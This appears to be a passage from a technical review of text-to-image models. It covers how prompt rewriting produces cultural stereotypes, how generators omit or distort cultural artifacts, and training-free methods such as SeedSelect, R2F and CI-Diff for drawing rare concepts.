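WORLDVIEW is a set of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Each of its 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", appears once in English with no place named and again in 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as an Italian prompt for a living room in Italy. The researchers sent the prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and to Google's Imagen 4, and collected the rewritten prompts.

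The effect of naming a place on the rewritten prompt was measured as one minus the cosine similarity between vectors for the versions with and without the place. Naming the United States changed the prompt least (0.21–0.31), and naming Finland, in Finnish, changed it most (up to 0.47). A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since a Finnish living room may well look different from a typical American one.

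A second score measures what Urman and colleagues call flattening. It averages the share of a place's added vocabulary that is distinctive and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest. Between 77% and 96% of their prompts contained at least one of the ten words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet". Prompts for Finland included snow and birches even when the topic was advertising or politics, while prompts for Egypt included pyramids and those for Mexico included sombreros.

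The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. Romania is presumably no more common in web data than Switzerland, so rarity alone doesn't explain the flattening.

To test whether GPT-Image's rewritten prompts cause stereotyped pictures, the researchers gave both the original and rewritten prompts to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two image models that don't rewrite prompts. They used English prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India. Another AI model described the pictures so that the researchers could count distinctive words in the descriptions.

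| Image model | Average flattening, original prompts | Average flattening, revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Lightning | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Flux 2 Dev | 0.85 | 0.98 |

With the revised prompts, kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones became distinctive of Britain. India was a partial exception. The image models added bindis, dhotis and curry even with the original prompts, and the revised prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

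This is good evidence of cause, since each comparison changes only the text. It doesn't measure the effect inside the commercial systems themselves, because the researchers couldn't give those systems' image models the unrevised prompts. A smaller test on Switzerland also found a separate effect of the prompt's language. (*SoS* (2026) examines that effect with prompts about 171 cultures in 14 languages.)

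Across the three commercial systems, only 33–46% of the visually distinctive words were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest must have come from the image models or the automatic descriptions, so fixing only the prompt rewriting would probably leave some stereotypes in place.

Safety filters can also affect a study's results. When Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of famous people from many countries in *CuRe*, it supplied only a third of them. When a filter blocks a picture, researchers can't tell from its absence whether the image model could have drawn the person.

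### Omission and distortion

A generator may leave out a group that the prompt doesn't name, and may depict the group wrongly even when the prompt names it. *CulturalFrames* (2025) makes a related distinction between cultural expectations that a prompt states and those it only implies.

Omission shows up in rates across many pictures. One picture of a male doctor isn't an error, but a thousand pictures of doctors with hardly any women suggest a problem, even though the model may draw female doctors well on request. Distortion can be visible in a single picture, although only someone familiar with the subject may notice it. A user who names Finland to avoid an American-looking default may get snow and birches, which replaces an omission with a distortion.

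Rege and colleagues studied distortion using 300 cultural artifacts from 64 countries, including foods, clothes and buildings. For each artifact, three people from its country rated pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1.

Better-known items don't always get higher ratings. Raters judged how likely they would be to find the pictured item in their country, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.83 for omurice, a Japanese omelette with rice, but only 0.31 for chicken biryani, which is much more famous. These comparisons are rough because each item had only three raters. Automatic scores can't replace human ratings, since even those that compared generated pictures with real ones had a rank correlation of at most about 0.5 with people's similarity ratings.

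The wording of a request can greatly change what a generator draws. In one example, a generator asked for "banku" drew a bank. When the prompt added that banku comes from Ghana, the generator drew a man. It drew food only when the prompt also called banku a type of dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater said the result looked like a generic dumpling.

This is weak evidence of the merging of rare and common variants seen in the toy networks, because the last prompt contained the word "dumpling". A model that had never stored anything about banku could draw the same picture by following that word. The same problem arises whenever a prompt names the common concept that the image resembles.

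### From bad pictures to possible causes

Changing the request can narrow down the causes of a bad picture without opening the model.

| Output | Possible causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute seldom appears when the prompt leaves it open | Skewed data, the model's defaults, prompt revision | Ask for the attribute by name |
| Stereotypes appear when the prompt names a place | Prompt revision, the image model's own associations | Give one image model both the original and revised prompts |
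| A rare name produces the wrong object | The name resembles another word, or the model never stored the concept | Describe the object without naming it |
| The object is of the right kind but has the wrong details | Missing details, merging, interference | Compare the relevant directions inside the model |

If a model draws a rare object correctly from some random starting points, it has probably stored enough to draw it. Failure is harder to interpret. When hundreds of attempts fail, as most of Kandinsky's attempts to draw bird feeders did, bad luck with the starting points is an unlikely explanation, but the model may have stored the concept and still be unable to retrieve it from text.

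Output studies can supply cases for testing whether overlap causes these failures, especially pairs of generators that fail on different concepts, but they can't establish overlap because they don't measure directions. If overlap is responsible for the missing bird feeders, the bird feeder's direction should overlap more with its neighbours in Kandinsky than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the reverse should hold for DVD discs. Both models' weights are public, so researchers could estimate these directions in each model from the same real photographs.

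## Repairing rare concepts without retraining

If someone can get a frozen model (one whose weights no longer change) to draw a concept it normally gets wrong, the weights probably hold more about the concept than the model's ordinary pictures show. This makes it less likely that the model never stored the concept, which is one of the four ways to fail. The inference is weaker when the repair gives more help, because enough outside guidance could make a model draw something it had never learned.

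### Searching for better starting noise

Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) published an early study of such repairs, *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*. They asked whether Stable Diffusion still encoded its rare classes or whether common classes had displaced them. They counted how often the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes appeared in the captions of LAION-2B. About a quarter of the names appeared fewer than 10,000 times, and a separate image classifier recognised only about half of the generated images of those classes. Pay phones and oxygen masks were among the failures.

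Several thousand examples should be enough to learn what a pay phone looks like, so the researchers suspected the starting noise. During training, a model turns a great variety of noise into dogs. For a rare class it practises on much less, so perhaps only some starting points lead to a good picture. Their method, SeedSelect, searches for one:

1. Generate a picture of the class from random noise.
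2. Compare it with a few reference photographs. One loss is the distance between CLIP's vector for the picture and the average of its vectors for the photographs. Another is the mean squared difference between the picture and the photographs, in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with.
3. Calculate how each number in the starting noise affects the combined loss, which gives the CLIP part a weight of 0.9, and adjust the noise to reduce it.
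4. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

The search takes one to four minutes per picture and leaves the weights unchanged. (An optional version also pushes the picture away from other classes, like the separating loss of Rodriguez and colleagues, but it changes only the noise.)

The table gives the share of pictures that a classifier assigned to the right class, for classes whose names appeared fewer than 10,000 times. The fine-tuned model was trained further on the reference photographs.

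| Test set | Rare classes | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Fine-tuned | SeedSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 256 | 52% | 61% | 76% |
| CUB (birds) | 178 | 52% | 61% | 81% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 7,070 | 27% | 34% | 69% |

On ImageNet classes with more than a million appearances, classifier accuracy was already 97% and hardly changed. People also favored SeedSelect on rare ImageNet classes, preferring its picture in 69% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 16%. SeedSelect also greatly improved pictures of hands, so unlucky noise affects common concepts too.

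### How much the photographs supply

Samuel and colleagues say that three to five photographs are typically enough, but their evaluation used up to 50 per class. The search can also put a lot of information into the noise, because it can adjust all 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers from which a 512 by 512 pixel picture starts. Researchers can often run a diffusion model backwards from a photograph to noise that roughly reproduces it, so suitable noise can determine much of a picture by itself. CLIP is another source of information, because its loss indicates which changes would make the picture look more like a pay phone.

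Still, the photographs alone don't seem to determine the results. An earlier method, which adds noise to the photographs themselves and has the model remove it, left accuracy on the rare ImageNet classes at 52%. SeedSelect also produced poor pictures of concepts with only a few examples in LAION-2B. If the photographs alone determined the results, the number of training examples should hardly matter. When the references were sketches of dogs, the model often produced natural-looking dogs anyway.

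Picking the best of 100 random starting points would be a cleaner test, since the choice supplies at most $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits of information. Whether it would work depends on how the failures are distributed across classes. If every iNaturalist class came out right in 27% of attempts, ten attempts would give at least one correct picture 96% of the time. If 27% of the classes always succeeded and the rest never did, extra attempts would not help. Running SeedSelect on a concept known to be absent from the training data would be another good control. If the pictures were just as good, we could not infer from SeedSelect's success that the model had stored a concept.

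SeedSelect doesn't change any feature directions, so when it repairs a class, the model can produce good pictures of that class despite any overlap between features. Overlap could still spoil most attempts if most starting points activate interfering features.

### Starting from a common substitute

Later methods need no outside photographs. In *Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a language model substitutes a more common, related concept for the requested one, such as "a hairy animal" for "a hairy frog". The image model starts with the common prompt, alternates between the two prompts at each denoising step, and finishes with the original alone. The language model also chooses when the alternation ends. With 50 steps, it ends after 5 for a rough shape and after 40 for fine details such as hair.

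The method, R2F, came from an experiment with flower-patterned animals. Stable Diffusion 3 drew them less accurately when the animal was rarer in LAION-400M, but using the prompt "flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps greatly improved the results.

Park and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation in which a common concept can help a related rare one just by making up for a lack of data, without involving overlap. In their example, two numbers describe each picture, one for the attribute and one for the object. The model's pictures of the rare concept are right on average, but the attribute has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1 because the model has seen too few examples. Pictures of the common concept have the correct spread, but their object is off by 10. Denoising follows the gradient of the log-probability, and mixing 80% of the rare concept's gradient with 20% of the common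 one's reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 while shifting the object by only 2. The 2-Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution falls from 19 to about 2.3.

The R2F paper introduces RareBench, a set of 320 prompts in eight groups of 40, to test the method. Examples include "a banana-shaped apple" and "a yawning crab". GPT-4o scored how well each picture matched its prompt, and R2F raised Stable Diffusion 3's average score from 61.5 to 75.7 out of 100. When people did the scoring, the average rose only from 67.0 to 73.7.

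Simpler wording explains a small part of the gain. On the five groups with a single object, having GPT-4o rephrase the prompts raised the average from 63.1 to 67.4, compared with 80.6 for R2F. (*Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) describes another method that moves from common to rare prompts.)

### Attention, subtraction and feedback

ADAPT, which Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) built on R2F, uses attention to time the switch between prompts. Attention measures how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word. When the highest attention values fall below a threshold, ADAPT replaces the common term with the rare one.

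It also changes the summary vector that a text encoder produces for the whole prompt. If $c_r$ and $c_f$ are the vectors for the rare and common prompts, ADAPT calculates

$$\Delta = c_r - \frac{c_f \cdot c_r}{\lVert c_f\rVert^2}\,c_f$$

and adds a multiple of $\Delta$ to a scaled-down $c_f$. Since $\Delta$ is perpendicular to $c_f$, this may look like a direct cure for overlap. But the vectors stand for whole prompts in a text encoder, not for features inside the image network. Lee and colleagues also tried a perpendicular decomposition on the more detailed word-by-word text input. The scores for the eight groups then averaged 32.7 (the paper prints 42.7), far below the 61.5 of the unmodified model. Making vectors perpendicular clearly isn't enough on its own.

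CI-Diff, from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, changes the noise prediction. Image generators usually make one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerate the difference by a factor $s$. CI-Diff adds another difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{rare}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}) + s_{\text{rare}}\,(\epsilon_{\text{rare}} - \epsilon_{\text{common}})$$

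For "a hairy octopus", the common prompt is "an octopus", so the last term exaggerates whatever the word "hairy" changes. Too much exaggeration ruins the octopus's shape, so CI-Diff also feeds in the outline of an ordinary octopus during most of the denoising.

Jiang and colleagues also tried replacing the common prompt with others. An empty prompt helped, but in the formula this only raises the ordinary guidance strength from $s$ to $s + s_{\text{rare}}$. An unrelated prompt such as "a car" helped too. The matching subject worked best overall, but some of the gain evidently doesn't depend on blocking a particular association.

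*RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback during generation. For "a thorny dolphin", the model first draws one reference picture for the object and one for the attribute. At each later step, CLIP compares the unfinished picture with both. If the thorns are fading early on, an add-on that accepts pictures as prompts pushes the picture towards the thorn reference and away from the dolphin one. If the dolphin is fading, it does the opposite. The main objection to SeedSelect applies less here because the model makes its own references, although CLIP and the add-on add knowledge from their own training.

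| Method | Image model | Score without method | Score with method | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3 | 61.5 | 75.7 | R2F study |
| ADAPT | Stable Diffusion 3 | 61.5 | 83.1 | ADAPT study |
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 | RADIANCE study |
| RADIANCE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 84.7 | RADIANCE study |
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3 | 73.6 | 75.1 | CI-Diff study |
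| CI-Diff | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 | 88.4 | CI-Diff study |

The CI-Diff study scored pictures with its own method, so its scores aren't comparable with the others. The averages in its two rows are calculated from its scores for the eight groups. By its method, R2F improved Stable Diffusion 3 by only 1.5 points, about a tenth of the gain in the original study. How much these repairs help is therefore much less certain than the rankings suggest.

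Repair also doesn't make up for a weak model. RADIANCE raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 33.9 to 44.0, still far below the score of an unrepaired Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Rare combinations of common things

Most RareBench prompts combine common concepts in rare ways. Frogs and hair are both common in pictures, for example, but hairy frogs are not. Ni and colleagues call this compositional rarity and point out that a model may be able to draw both parts separately. GPT judged which prompts were rare, and nobody counted how often these combinations appear in the training data.

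A successful repair then shows that the model can combine two concepts it had already learned. It is weak evidence about whether the weights hold a good representation of a pay phone or an obscure bird. SeedSelect is better evidence for concepts that are themselves rare, despite its use of photographs. The flower-patterned animals are an intermediate case because the animal's own frequency varied.

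### Interference or expectation

These methods could work for two reasons. The direction for "hairy" may overlap with the directions of features that "octopus" normally activates, such as smooth skin, so weakening those features reduces interference. Or the model may have learned that octopuses aren't hairy, and the repair counteracts this association.

CI-Diff's formula fits the second explanation even if there is no overlap. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the negative gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture. The added term therefore pushes towards pictures that are more probable under "a hairy octopus" than under "an octopus". This would counteract a preference for smooth octopuses regardless of how the network stored it.

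The same applies to *DCR* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026), a method for video models. For "a snowy beach", it calculates how the model's prediction for a tropical beach differs from its prediction for a snowy one, then removes the part of the guidance that points along this difference. This is geometrically similar to removing overlap, but it acts on the network's outputs, not its features. Kang and Zwicker found that the unrepaired model's videos for the rare prompt closely matched videos made from the common prompt alone, which either explanation could account for.

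*Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) gives better evidence for learned expectations. When asked for a mouse chasing a cat, image models tend to draw a cat chasing a mouse, yet they can draw a mouse chasing a boy. On ten such reversed actions, an automatic score for how well SDXL's pictures matched a text averaged 57 for the request and 80 for its reverse. Both orders involve a mouse, a cat and chasing, so if overlap among these three directions caused the error, the usual order should suffer too, but it doesn't. The overlap explanation would need more specific features, such as "mouse as chaser".

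R2F did little for these prompts. It narrowed the gap between the two scores from 23 points to 16, but the score for matching the request fell from 57 to 43.

Both explanations can also be true at once, because a network can store an expectation as an overlap, as the networks in Prieto and colleagues' work did. The overlap would then reflect the data, and widening the network might not remove it.

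### What to measure before and after

None of these repairs changes the weights of the image model, so they can't move its feature directions apart. They can only change how active the features are. Suppose a later layer reads feature $i$ along a direction $r_i$, scaled so that $r_i \cdot w_i = 1$. Its reading is

$$r_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} f_j\,(r_i \cdot w_j)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of the feature itself and the sum is interference. Suppose the reading for "hairy" rises from 0.4 to 0.9 after a repair. If interference was the problem, $f_i$ might have been 1 all along, with the sum shrinking from −0.6 to −0.1. If the model didn't expect hair, $f_i$ itself might have risen from 0.4 to 0.9, with no interference before or after. The reading alone can't distinguish these cases, and neither can the finished picture.

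To settle the question, researchers would therefore need to record activations with and without the repair, at the same layer and denoising step and from the same starting noise, and estimate both parts of the reading. They could get the storage directions from separate real pictures, but they would also have to find out how later layers read them. To check the cause, they could then weaken only the overlapping neighbours in the unrepaired run. If interference was responsible, this should improve the picture more than weakening equally active features that usually accompany the object but don't overlap with the attribute.

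None of these studies reports such a measurement. Jiang and colleagues come closest by comparing attention maps. In the middle and late steps, attention to the unusual word spread out and weakened without CI-Diff but stayed on the object with it. This shows that the repair changes something inside the network, but an attention map doesn't separate a feature's own strength from interference. SDXL would be a practical model in which to make this measurement, because CI-Diff works on it and Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues have already trained sparse autoencoders on its bottleneck activations.
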